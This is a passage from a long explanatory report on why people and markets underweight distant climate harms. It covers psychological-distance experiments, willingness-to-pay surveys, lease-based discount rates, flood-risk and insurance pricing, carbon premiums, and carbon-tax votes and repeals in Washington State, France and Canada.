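| Experiments that try to reduce distance | 34 | 57,855 | effect of 0.03 |

A correlation of −0.24 means that variation in how distant climate change feels is associated with about 6 per cent of the variation in how much people do about it (0.24²). The effect in the experiments is close to zero. If 100 people were ranked by how much they did for the climate, a typical message would move the person in the middle up about two places.

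The surveys can show a link between distance and action that the experiments do not, because something else may cause both. People who worry about the climate are likely to see climate change as close and to act on it. If worry has a correlation of −0.5 with distance and 0.5 with action, worry alone would produce a correlation of −0.25 between distance and action, even if distance had no effect on action. Political views could have the same effect.

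The questionnaires may also exaggerate the link. In an early British survey that Wang and colleagues describe, five of the ten questions about distance measured how uncertain climate change seemed. Someone who doubts that the climate is changing scores as "distant" on such questions, so the survey was partly comparing sceptics with believers, and sceptics would be expected to do less. Langlais and colleagues found that the strength of the link depended on the scale used and on which kinds of distance it covered.

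But the trials might also miss a real effect if their messages fail to make climate change feel closer. If distance causes the whole −0.24 and a typical message has an effect of only 0.15 on distance, the message's effect on action would be about 0.04 (0.24 × 0.15), which is almost what the trials found. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, report that attempts to make climate change feel closer in time or to people like oneself changed distance inconsistently. The trials are therefore good evidence that the usual messages have little effect on action, but weaker evidence that distance doesn't matter.

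Wang and colleagues measured distance and abstract thinking separately, although earlier researchers had tended to treat them as one thing. In their first survey, of just over 200 Australians, people who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make personal sacrifices. A second survey of about the same size did not find this link. In an experiment with 319 people, changing how close or how concrete climate change seemed did not increase donations or other climate-friendly behaviour. Thinking abstractly was unrelated to feeling distant in all three studies, although the two should go together according to construal level theory. The studies could have missed a modest link because their samples were small, but the lack of a link in all three makes the theory a doubtful guide to climate campaigns.

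Van Valkengoed and colleagues also found some studies with the opposite result, in which people who saw the harm falling on distant countries were more willing to act, perhaps because it seemed unfair.

### A trial in 63 countries

Researchers usually test one message at a time, on different people and with different measures, which makes messages hard to compare. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked experts to propose messages and tested 11 of them in a single study of 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message presented climate change as an immediate, local threat and asked people to reflect on how it affected them. A control group read a passage from a novel.

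Everyone then answered questions about the climate and could earn trees for a planting charity by doing tedious work. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could do up to eight pages and could stop at any time.

| What the researchers measured | Most effective message | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, from 0 to 100 | Climate change as near and personal | up 2.3 points |
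| Support for climate policies, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to a future child or relative | up 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact online | Alarming information | up 12.1 per cent |
| Trees planted, from 0 to 8 | None | no increase |

The message about nearness raised belief but appeared to reduce tree planting. The alarming information also appeared to reduce tree planting, which seems to count against the idea that people would do more if they were more afraid. But both took a long time to read, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey may be less willing to search pages of numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, five other messages raised tree planting, but the one about nearness did not. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

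Belief already averaged about 86 out of 100, so no message could raise it much. The letter to a future relative had a much smaller effect than the similar imaginary journey to 2050 in the Taiwanese survey, though the letter trial asked for ratings and the survey asked people to choose between taxes. The trial's policy questions also mixed carbon taxes with painless measures such as protecting forests and keeping rivers clean.

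The strongest evidence for reducing distance comes from some of the same researchers. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) reports a further task that participants in six countries did straight after the main trial. In each of 24 rounds, people chose between resting for ten seconds, which earned a small donation, and clicking a set number of boxes in ten seconds, which earned a larger donation if they succeeded. The number ranged from 50 to 95 per cent of the person's maximum in an earlier test. Half the rounds raised money for a charity that cuts carbon emissions and half for one that feeds the hungry. Resting took as long as clicking, so nobody could save time by choosing to rest.

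People in the control group worked more often for the food charity than for the climate charity. Those who had read the message about nearness showed no such preference. Their willingness to work for the climate charity, relative to the food charity, was about 3.5 percentage points higher than the control group's. Each person had 12 climate rounds, so the difference is less than half an extra choice per person.

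Cutler and colleagues say their result differs from that of the tree task because the tree task rewarded people with time to spare, and 61 per cent of participants reached its maximum, compared with 27 per cent in the clicking task. They also excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks or missed too many rounds. That left 3,055 of the 5,866 who had reached the task, so the result describes roughly the more diligent half.

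The measure was also relative, so willingness to work for the climate could have risen compared with food partly because people worked less for food. And testing 11 messages, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false success, will often produce at least one. Under a stricter test, the message about nearness would fail on people's raw choices but pass on a second measure, an estimate of how much each person discounts a donation for the effort it takes. The effect is probably real but very small, and Cutler and colleagues measured it within minutes of the message.

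Environmental agencies encourage people to calculate their carbon footprint, an idea that the oil company BP first developed and promoted. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compares many ways of changing behaviour, telling people their footprint did not work, though some other strategies did.

### What people say they would pay

A message can do little if people are already willing to act and something else is stopping them. Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6 per cent said they would give a smaller amount. The share willing to give 1 per cent ranged from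 30 to 93 per cent across countries and was above half in 114 of them. Worldwide, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

People in poor countries were more willing than those in rich ones, with 78 per cent saying yes in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 per cent in the richest. People in hot countries were also more willing than those in cold ones. Andre and colleagues suggest that hotter countries have already suffered more damage, and that people in rich countries may expect to have to change their lives more.

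One per cent of the world's output is a little over $1.1 trillion a year, or about $20 for each of the roughly 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases the world emits annually. That is more than three times the $6 a tonne that emitters pay on average today, but about a ninth of the EPA's estimate of the harm from each tonne.

Andre and colleagues also asked people to guess how many of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points below the share who said they would. A chart from Our World in Data shows that people guessed too low, on average, in all 125 countries. Van Valkengoed told the news site Grist that the popular belief in psychological distance might be one reason for the low guesses, since people who keep hearing that nobody cares may come to believe it.

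The misjudgement could matter because many people contribute only if they think others will, as the players in Kölle and Lauer's experiment did. A person whose guess was 10 points higher was about 4.6 points more likely to be willing to pay. If that link is causal, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But generous people may assume that others are like them, in which case correcting the guess would change little. One of the 11 messages in the 63-country trial told people how many of their compatriots see climate change as an emergency. It did not increase tree planting either, except in the later analysis that allowed for time.

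Saying yes to a survey costs nothing. The question also leaves out who would collect the money and how they would spend it, and doubts about this seem to drive much of the resistance to real taxes. Even so, in an American sample, people who said they would give 1 per cent donated 43 per cent more real money to a climate charity than those who said they would not. The question therefore separates more willing people from less willing ones, but it cannot show how many would keep paying every month.

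People may therefore be less wrong about each other than the gap suggests. Someone who guesses 43 per cent may be predicting how many people would pay in practice, whereas 69 per cent is the share who say they would. If some of those who say yes would not follow through, the share who would actually pay could be closer to 43 per cent.

### Competing worries

Weber warned that raising concern about warming might lower concern about other risks, because people can only worry so much. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry. It is another possible reason why distant harms get little weight, since there is nearly always something more pressing to worry about.

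*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) used the pandemic as a test, surveying the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and people rated climate change as a bigger threat than the virus. Because the same people answered both times, the result can't be explained by a difference in who was surveyed. But concern might have risen without the pandemic, and we can't tell from these surveys whether it would have.

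Other evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites studies in which climate worry, online discussion of the climate and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic, and others in which worry fell during wars. Some psychologists instead expect fear of one danger to spread to others, as *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains. These findings may be compatible if a crisis stops people talking about the climate more easily than it changes their minds. That could still affect policy, because politicians respond to what people are talking about.

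### Getting used to the heat

Gilbert's last argument was that people do not notice slow change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues tested this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), using 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about the weather and compared the temperature with that of the same week in the 1980s.

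Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but stopped remarking on it after about five years of similarly unusual weeks. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather from two to eight years earlier, and especially from two to four. The researchers also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made people gloomier, and this effect had not faded after five to ten years.

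People can miss a great deal of warming if their idea of normal shifts with the climate. A place that warms by 0.5°C every decade will be 2.5°C hotter after 50 years. But a resident who compares today with five years ago will find a difference of only 0.25°C, which ordinary variation from year to year easily hides. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to a high-emissions scenario. They found that American temperatures would be only slightly above the shifting baseline throughout this century, and would seem colder than expected in about a quarter of years.

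Twitter users who share their location are not typical Americans, and people who stop mentioning the heat may still believe, like most people in the polls, that the climate is changing. Noticing the weather seems only loosely connected to believing in climate change. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* describes a survey of 1,605 people about the weather in 2022. Those who had lived through more record-hot days rated the year's heat as worse but were not significantly more likely to believe in climate change.

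How a chart displays slow warming can make the warming more striking. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about an imaginary town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Half saw a chart of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends in the two charts were equally strong. People who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, while those who saw the temperature chart rated it at 6.6. The lake group also perceived a larger change in temperature than the temperature group did. The effect was similar with records from five real lakes, although the researchers had picked lakes with especially clear trends.

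Liu and colleagues think the lake chart works because it seems to show a sudden change. In another experiment, 73 per cent of people saw a turning point in the lake chart and 56 per cent saw one in the temperature chart, though neither had one. The data are accurate, but part of the extra concern comes from misreading them. They also measured only how serious people thought the change was. In the 63-country trial, the message about nearness also raised ratings, but the people who read it planted no more trees.

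## Market prices: the far future and the risk of floods

People buying flats have far more at stake than players in the climate games. In a few countries, the price of a flat depends partly on who will own it a century from now. If buyers ignored the far future, ownership that far ahead would not affect the price.

### Flats that go back to the landlord

In England, Wales and Singapore, a freeholder owns a home for ever. A leaseholder pays nearly the whole price at the start and owns the home for a fixed term, often 99, 125 or 999 years, after which it goes back to the freeholder. Leaseholders can sell, and the buyer gets the remaining years. Two identical flats, one freehold and one with 100 years left, give their owners the same use for the next 100 years. The difference in price is therefore what buyers will pay today for the years after that.

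*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) compares nearly 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013, adjusting for location, size, age and other features.

| Years left on the lease | Price compared with a freehold flat |
|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% lower |
| 100–124 | 10% lower |
| 125–149 | 8% lower |
| 150–300 | 3% lower |
| More than 700 | about the same |

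In Singapore, homes with 96 to 100 years left sold for about 12 per cent less than freeholds.

To turn a price gap into a discount rate, suppose that rents grow at a yearly rate g and that buyers discount them at r. A freehold is worth all the future rents, which add up to D ÷ (r − g), where D is this year's rent. The buyer of a T-year lease misses the rents after year T. By then rents will have grown by a factor of e^(gT), and discounting shrinks them by e^(−rT), where e is 2.718, the constant used for continuous compounding. The missing rents are therefore worth this fraction of the freehold:

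price gap = e^(−(r − g)T)

If a 100-year lease sells for 15 per cent less than a freehold, the discount rate (r) minus rent growth (g) is 1.9 per cent a year, because e^(−1.9) is 0.15. Giglio and colleagues put rent growth at 0.7 per cent a year after inflation, the highest figure in their data, which makes r 2.6 per cent. A 10 per cent gap would make r 3 per cent, so the often-quoted 2.6 per cent depends on the 15 per cent gap.

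Housing as a whole has returned much more than that, at least 6.5 per cent a year after inflation. If buyers discounted all rents at 6.5 per cent, a 100-year lease on a £300,000 flat would sell for about £900 less than the freehold. The actual gap is £30,000 to £45,000. Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount the next few years' rent at a high rate and distant rent at a low one, much like people in laboratory experiments. The discount rate that best fits the prices starts above 13 per cent a year and falls towards 1.4 per cent for the very far future.

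Worse flats or tighter rules do not seem to explain why buyers pay less for short leases. Rents on about 29,000 London flats did not depend on the length of the lease, so tenants evidently found the flats equally good to live in. Leaseholds also took only slightly longer to sell than freeholds, and their owners had similar incomes.

A buyer may pay for the distant years of a lease without caring about great-grandchildren. Someone who buys a 100-year lease may plan to sell it in 20 years to someone who will also want to resell it, and British banks become wary of lending on leases with fewer than about 60 years left. Because each owner considers what the next one will pay, the rent of 2126 can affect today's price even if each owner looks only a few decades ahead.

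### How firm is the 2.6 per cent?

In *How Do Households Discount over Centuries?*, Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo (2016) disputed the Singapore results. Giglio and colleagues had compared homes only within the same five-digit postcode, which in Singapore often covers a single development whose flats all have the same kind of lease. Fesselmeyer and colleagues used larger areas and only new apartments. They found that leases with 825 to 986 years left sold for 4 to 6 per cent less than freeholds, where Giglio and colleagues had found no gap.

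Taken at face value, this means buyers paid substantial sums for rents that begin after the year 2800. It implies a discount rate that falls to about 0.5 per cent after four or five centuries. The published version, *Declining discount rates in Singapore's market for privately developed apartments* (Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo, 2022), gives a wider range of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent by year 400. But buyers may pay more for a freehold because they like the idea of owning one, or expect less trouble with it. If so, part of the gap on 99-year leases also has nothing to do with patience. Taking 5 percentage points off Singapore's 12 per cent gap would raise the estimated discount rate from about 2.9 to 3.4 per cent.

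Since 1993 most leaseholders in England and Wales have had the right to buy extra years, at a price that a tribunal sets if the two sides cannot agree. A short lease is therefore worth more than its remaining years alone, which brings its price closer to that of a long lease and makes buyers look less patient than they are. Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt (2018), in *The time value of housing*, avoided this problem by using central London sales from 1987 to 1992. They still found that discount rates fall further into the future, though the rates were higher than in later sales.

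In *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2024) doubt that any comparison of different flats can account for everything that makes one better than another. They followed the same flats through more than 130,000 lease extensions and compared their price rises with those of similar flats whose leases had not changed.

| Study | Sales | r − g | r, with rent growth of 0.7% | Price gap this implies for a 100-year lease |
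|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracke and colleagues | central London, 1987–92 | about 3% | 3.7% | 5% |
| Bäcker-Peral and colleagues | England and Wales, 2000–06 | 5.3% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Giglio and colleagues | England and Wales, 2004–13 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 15% |
| Bracke and colleagues | central London, 2004–13 | 2% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Bäcker-Peral and colleagues | England and Wales, 2023 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 6% |

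Bäcker-Peral and colleagues warn that the levels of their rates are not strictly comparable with those of Giglio and colleagues, because the leases differ in length. But the two methods give very different estimates for the early 2000s. The rate also clearly changes over time, and the 2.6 per cent figure is one estimate from one decade. Still, every rate in the table is well below the roughly 9 per cent needed to bring Barrage and Nordhaus's estimate of climate damage down to $6 a tonne, the average that emitters pay. If home buyers are any guide, impatience alone cannot explain today's carbon prices.

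Houses are also a risky investment because their prices usually fall in financial crises and wars, so r includes some compensation for risk. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, argue that if warming acts like a disaster, cutting emissions works as insurance and the right rate for climate spending is below 2.6 per cent. If Barrage and Nordhaus are right that cutting emissions pays off best in good times, the rate could be higher than 2.6 per cent. Lease prices cannot show which view is right.

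### Homes that may flood

A buyer can read the length of a lease in the contract, but has to find out the risk of flooding, and may not want to know. In *Unpriced Climate Risk and the Potential Consequences of Overvaluation*, Gourevitch, Kousky and colleagues (2023) used a model of the flood risk to each American property to calculate how far prices would have to fall to cover 30 years of expected damage. They compared this with how far prices had actually fallen, and estimated that homes at risk were overvalued by $121 billion to $237 billion in total.

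Estimates of how much flood-prone houses are overvalued depend on the discount rate. Suppose a house faces $2,000 of expected flood damage a year. Thirty years of that damage is worth about $39,000 today at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $25,000 at 7 per cent. If buyers take only $10,000 off the price for the risk, the house is overvalued by about $29,000 at the lower rate and $15,000 at the higher one.

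The total overvaluation is only about a quarter to a half of one per cent of the American housing market, which is worth roughly $48 trillion, but the losses are concentrated. The most overvalued homes tend to be in coastal counties where the law does not require sellers to disclose flood risk and where fewer people worry about climate change. Low-income households could lose as much as 10 per cent of their homes' value, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *US Housing Market Overvalued by $200 Billion Due to Unpriced Climate Risks*.

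Differences in belief can keep a price too high even when many people know the risk. Bakkensen and Barrage (2022) surveyed Rhode Island residents door to door in *Going Underwater?*. Many underestimated their flood risk, and people who worried less were more likely to live by the water. If ten people consider a beach house and seven expect it to flood, one of the other three will buy it because they will bid the most. Prices can stay high until a flood, a new map or an insurance bill changes the optimists' minds, and may then fall quickly.

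In Florida, house prices were slow to reflect the risk from rising seas. *Housing, Climate Risk, and Insurance* (Keys, 2025) describes a study of homes within a mile of the coast, some lower-lying and so more exposed than others. From 2013, sales of the more exposed homes fell behind those of their neighbours, but prices held up for several years because sellers kept asking as much as before. Looking at prices alone in those years would have given the false impression that buyers did not care about the risk. The exposed homes took longer to sell, and sellers only gradually lowered their prices. By 2019 buyers wanted a discount of 6.7 per cent.

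In their 2021 paper, Giglio and colleagues counted how often property advertisements in four coastal states mentioned hurricanes, flood zones and similar risks. When the share of such advertisements doubled, homes that a six-foot rise in sea level would flood lost 2 to 3 per cent of their value compared with others in the same postal district. Their rents did not change. Buyers paid less because the homes' future now looked worse, but tenants can leave, so they had no reason to pay less. However, buyers were responding to how much people talked about the risk, which may be more or less than the risk warrants.

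Buyers elsewhere also take some account of climate risk. In Australian regions where flood risk lowers prices, a typical home at risk was worth A$75,500 less in April 2025 than a typical home without that risk, according to the Climate Council's *Property Value Report*. *Dynamics of the long term housing yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2025), the published version of the British lease study, found that long-term yields have stayed higher in regions more exposed to climate risk, as they would if buyers wanted compensation for it. Neither finding shows that the markdown is large enough to cover the risk.

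### The insurance bill

Many buyers never look at a flood model, but American mortgage lenders require home insurance, so buyers pay a premium every year. In *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, Keys and Mulder (2024) calculated 74 million premiums from mortgage payments. The average premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28 per cent after inflation. Rising construction costs explain about 35 per cent of the increase. Another 20 per cent came from insurers charging more for the same disaster risk. In 2017, homeowners in a district where disaster risk was one standard deviation higher paid $220 more a year, and in 2024 they paid $615 more.

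Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against hurricanes and wildfires that damage thousands of homes at once. The price of reinsurance for American catastrophes doubled between 2018 and 2024. Keys and Mulder estimate that, in the 10% of districts most exposed to such catastrophes, this increase added $425 to the yearly home insurance premium in 2024 and lowered the average home's value by nearly $44,000.

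An extra cost of $425 a year for ever is worth $425 ÷ r today, where r is the discount rate, so it is worth $44,000 only if r is about 1 per cent. At 5 per cent it would be worth $8,500. Either buyers are extremely patient, or they expect the extra cost to grow. If they discount at 5 per cent and expect it to grow by 4 per cent a year, its value today is the same as at 1 per cent with no growth. The second explanation fits another finding by Keys and Mulder, that prices fell most where models predict that the risk will rise.

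The $44,000 figure may not hold up. In a 2025 summary of an earlier round of the work, with data to 2023, Keys put the average fall at $8,400. *Why has home insurance gone up so much?*, in the trade magazine Insurance Business, reports that reinsurance has begun to get cheaper and quotes a forecast that the average premium will rise only 4 per cent in 2026. If the most exposed homes stay cheap while reinsurance prices fall, buyers are probably reacting to climate risk and not just to insurance premiums.

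Premiums are also an imperfect measure of climate risk. Policies usually last one year, so an insurer doesn't need to charge for storms in 2060. According to Resources for the Future's *The Evolving US Homeowners Insurance Market*, 27 states require a regulator to approve increases, and insurers in strictly regulated states raise premiums less in response to risk and make up the money elsewhere. In California a proposed increase of more than 7 per cent leads to a public hearing, so most insurers ask for just under 7 per cent. Some insurers have responded by leaving. In 2023 insurers declined to renew about 1 per cent of policies nationally, but 9 to 10 per cent in several Florida counties.

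The brief also cites an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that three quarters of the rise in insurers' losses worldwide since 1970 came from more people and more wealth in risky places. Wildfire in North America is the exception, because these factors caused only about a third of the growth in losses there. Homeowners can therefore learn about their risk from rising premiums, but only part of the rise is due to warming.

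### Betting on the temperature

Professional traders have more reason than home buyers to predict the climate accurately. Energy companies and others trade weather futures, contracts whose payout depends on how hot or cold a city is over a month or season. A gas supplier that would lose money in a mild winter can buy a contract that pays out if the winter is mild.

*Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2021) compared the prices of weather futures for eight American cities between 2001 and 2020 with weather records and climate models. The prices shifted towards warmer weather at about the pace the models projected. Where the models and the recent records differed, prices followed the models more closely. Traders seem to accept the warming when denying it would lose them money, whatever they say in public. But the contracts pay out within months, so their prices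 are evidence that traders recognise the warming that has happened, and reveal little about how anyone values what happens in 2100.

### Do shareholders charge for emissions?

Share prices reflect expectations further into the future, because a company's value depends on its profits for decades. If investors expect governments to tax carbon dioxide, they should pay less for shares in high-emitting firms. A share that costs less for the same expected profit earns a higher return, and economists call this extra return a carbon premium. *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) reports a carbon premium among American companies. Firms with higher total emissions had earned higher returns, even after allowing for their size and other features that usually predict returns.

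Critics think the result comes from the data. Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, point out that many firms do not report emissions, so data companies estimate them, partly from figures such as sales. They found a link with returns for these estimates but not for the emissions that firms disclosed. The link also disappeared when they measured emissions relative to firm size. Bolton and Kacperczyk prefer total emissions because a carbon tax would fall on every tonne.

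Zhang (2025), in *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, also objects to matching a firm's emissions to its returns in the same year. A firm that is having a good year sells more, emits more and sees its shares rise, but investors learn the emissions figure only much later, so the match wrongly assumes they already knew it. When Zhang allowed for the delay, high-emitting firms in the United States had lower returns than others, and worldwide there was no clear difference. Lower returns do not prove that investors ignore carbon, however. If worries about the climate grew unexpectedly during those years, investors would have sold high-emitting shares, and the falling prices would have lowered returns even if investors had wanted a premium for holding them all along.

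Even a clear carbon premium would measure only what investors expect emissions to cost the company. A coal firm's share price could accurately reflect every likely tax and lawsuit while the firm paid nothing for the damage it caused.

### The buyer's own risk and everyone else's harm

Flooded houses and free emissions are different problems, though the news describes both as "unpriced" climate costs. When a buyer pays too much for a house that will flood, the risk is mispriced. The buyer or a later owner bears the loss, and anyone who notices the error can benefit by selling or refusing to buy. Free emissions create an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale, so nobody profits from noticing it.

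Suppose a couple buy a house near the sea in Miami and a petrol car that burns 1,700 litres a year. The car emits about four tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which does about $740 of damage around the world at the EPA's estimate of $190 a tonne. If their house bears a billionth of that damage, it loses less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The couple have a strong financial reason to check the flood map before they buy and practically none to drive less. If every buyer in Miami understood the flood risk perfectly, house prices there would fall, but the price of petrol would not change.

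Buyers can therefore value the distant future even while emitting carbon dioxide is free. The London buyer who pays £30,000 extra for the years after 2126 can sell those years to someone else. But nobody can buy the absence of a tonne of carbon dioxide and sell it to the people who will be spared the damage, so today's price cannot reflect their gain.

The remedies differ too. Better maps, laws requiring sellers to disclose past floods, and insurance premiums that reflect the risk would correct house prices and discourage building on flood plains. Only a carbon price or a similar rule would make the driver pay for the emissions. Correcting house prices may help indirectly by giving owners of exposed homes a reason to want climate policy, as Colgan and colleagues' account of threatened assets predicts. But a homeowner who has just lost $44,000 gets the full benefit of a sea wall or subsidised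 insurance and almost none of the benefit of a local carbon tax, so is likely to ask for the sea wall first.

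## Votes and government decisions on paying now

A government or a majority of voters can make a driver in Miami pay for a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody in the property market can. Voters in Washington State have voted three times on charging for carbon emissions, French drivers blocked roads over a carbon tax, and Canada charged households for six years and then stopped.

### Three votes in Washington State

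In 2016 Washington State held the first American vote on a carbon tax. Initiative 732 would have taxed emissions from fossil fuels and given the money back by cutting the sales tax and manufacturers' taxes and adding to a federal tax credit for low-paid workers. In 2018 supporters of carbon pricing proposed Initiative 1631, which would also have charged for emissions but spent the money on clean energy and other environmental projects.

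Both ballot measures lost. In 2021 Washington's legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act without a public vote. The act caps emissions and makes large polluters buy permits. In 2024 voters rejected an attempt to repeal it, which the hedge-fund manager Brian Heywood had financed (Hu, *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law*).

| Year | What a Yes vote meant | Share voting Yes |
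|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A new carbon tax, with the money returned through tax cuts | 41% |
| 2018 | A new carbon fee, with the money spent on environmental projects | 43% |
| 2024 | Repeal of the existing permit market | 38% |

The 2024 figure comes from the election-night count of 61.7 to 38.3 per cent in Cornfield's *Voters reject measure to repeal landmark Washington climate law*.

The No side won all three times, but a No vote meant having no carbon price in 2016 and 2018 and keeping one in 2024. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote against change, so the 2024 result may overstate how far opinion had moved. By then the law had also raised billions of dollars for projects around the state, and repeal would have taken that money away. Party loyalty doesn't explain the whole margin. The Sightline Institute (2024), a Seattle think tank, noted during the count that the law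 was ahead by more than Kamala Harris was in the state.

Polls had suggested that a carbon tax could pass. In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019) estimated that the Washington campaigns cut support by 20 percentage points. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group that went through an event with the change in a group that did not. They attributed opposition in the average precinct, a small voting district, to resistance to higher energy prices. In the published version, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) say more cautiously that expected energy costs "partly" explain it.

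Ideology, measured from votes on other initiatives, explained 90 per cent of the differences between precincts in support for the tax. This does not mean that ideology decided nine votes in ten, because the figure leaves out anything that changed support equally everywhere. If higher petrol prices had lowered support by ten points in every precinct, ideology would still have explained 90 per cent of the differences.

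In separate work on the 2016 vote, Anderson estimated that 67 per cent of Democrats and Greens supported the tax, against 7 per cent of Republicans and Libertarians. With 41 per cent support overall, those figures imply that Democrats and Greens made up about 57 per cent of voters. The tax would have needed support from more than 80 per cent of them to pass. Its tax cuts won over very few conservatives, and several environmental groups withheld their support because the tax raised nothing for the projects they wanted.

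Campaign money may have decided the 2018 vote. Opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million, roughly twice as much as supporters, and the fee fell less than seven points short. But the 2016 tax lost by more, even though its opponents spent only a small fraction of that amount.

### France and the yellow vests

France began taxing the carbon in fuel in 2014 at €7 a tonne. By 2018 the rate was €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €55 in January 2019. Together with a separate increase in the diesel tax, this would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel. Oil prices had already pushed up the price of fuel over the previous year. On 17 November 2018, more than a quarter of a million people blocked roads and roundabouts, wearing the yellow vests that French drivers must carry. The government dropped the increase in early December, and the rate stayed at €44.60 for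 years afterwards.

Most of the carbon revenue went into the general budget. The government had just replaced the tax on large fortunes with a narrower one on property, so many protesters thought that commuters were paying for a tax cut for the rich.

In early 2019, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people on whether they would accept a carbon tax of €50 a tonne if the revenue was returned as a payment of €110 a year to every adult. About 70 per cent said they would not accept it, and only 10 per cent approved (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022).

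A tax of €50 a tonne adds about 11.5 cents to a litre of petrol before sales tax. A couple who burn 1,400 litres a year would pay €161 and receive €220. A couple who burn 2,500 litres would pay about €288 and lose €68 overall, and couples who heat their home with gas or oil would pay more. Douenne and Fabre calculated that about 70 per cent of households would gain, but only 14 per cent of people expected to. A majority also thought the tax would hurt the poor most and do little for the environment.

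These beliefs were hard to correct. Douenne and Fabre told some people whether a household like theirs would probably gain or lose, and opponents of the tax tended to disregard good news. When the information did change a belief, support rose considerably, so beliefs did influence people's views of the tax. But opponents' reluctance to accept good news suggests that some people expected to lose because they already disliked the tax or distrusted the government behind it.

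The survey came after months of protest and described a payment that the real tax had never included. It is therefore better evidence about whether a rebate could have saved the tax in 2019 than about why people first protested at the roundabouts.

### Canada's refunded carbon price

Canada had already adopted a policy close to the one Douenne and Fabre's respondents rejected. Its federal fuel charge began in 2019 and reached C$80 a tonne in 2024, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. In the eight provinces where the charge applied, most of the money went back to households in equal payments. In the last full year, a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120. If it burned 3,000 litres of petrol and heated its house with 2,400 cubic metres of gas, it paid about C$890 directly, roughly C$230 less than it received.

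Most households received more than they paid, and poorer ones gained most, according to the government's statement with the order that ended the charge, *Regulations Amending Schedule 2 to the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2025). Many Canadians believed otherwise. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years to "axe the tax". Ontario's government made petrol stations display stickers showing the cost of the charge, until a court struck down the law. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, parliament's independent costing office, estimated that most households lost once it included the effect on wages and investment income. In 2024 it admitted that its estimates had wrongly counted the carbon price on industry.

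The government also weakened its own case for the carbon charge in 2023 by suspending it on heating oil but not on natural gas. Heating oil is most common in the Atlantic provinces.

Mark Carney became prime minister on 14 March 2025, and the next day the cabinet set the carbon charge on fuel to zero from 1 April, skipping consultation to meet that date. The carbon price on large industry stayed. Carney's Liberals won the April election after trailing badly at the start of the year, but President Trump's tariffs and talk of annexing Canada had transformed the campaign, so it is impossible to tell from the result how many votes the Liberals gained by ending the charge.

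Officials estimated that ending the charge would add 12.6 million tonnes of emissions by 2030 and $3.8 billion of climate damage. They put the gain to households at $19.2 billion, or about $1,500 for each extra tonne. The gain per tonne is so large partly because other policies, including a rule that would make carmakers sell more electric cars, covered the same emissions, so the charge itself was preventing few. In October 2024 the Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated that the charge would cut emissions by 15 million tonnes by 2030, compared with 3.3 million in the new analysis. But the earlier estimate measured the charge against a Canada that had never priced carbon, while the new one assumed the other rules would remain. In 2026 the government proposed to repeal the most important of those rules.

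### Why rebates did not win support

Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of the carbon charge. They report in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* that many people did not know they received a rebate or thought it was smaller than it was. The rebates had done little to increase support for carbon pricing, and telling people the true amount did not increase support either.

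Canadian drivers saw the price of petrol every week, but the carbon rebate came a few times a year, at first under a name that many people did not recognise. Better labelling might have helped. The government renamed the payment in 2024, but the carbon charge on fuel ended a year later.
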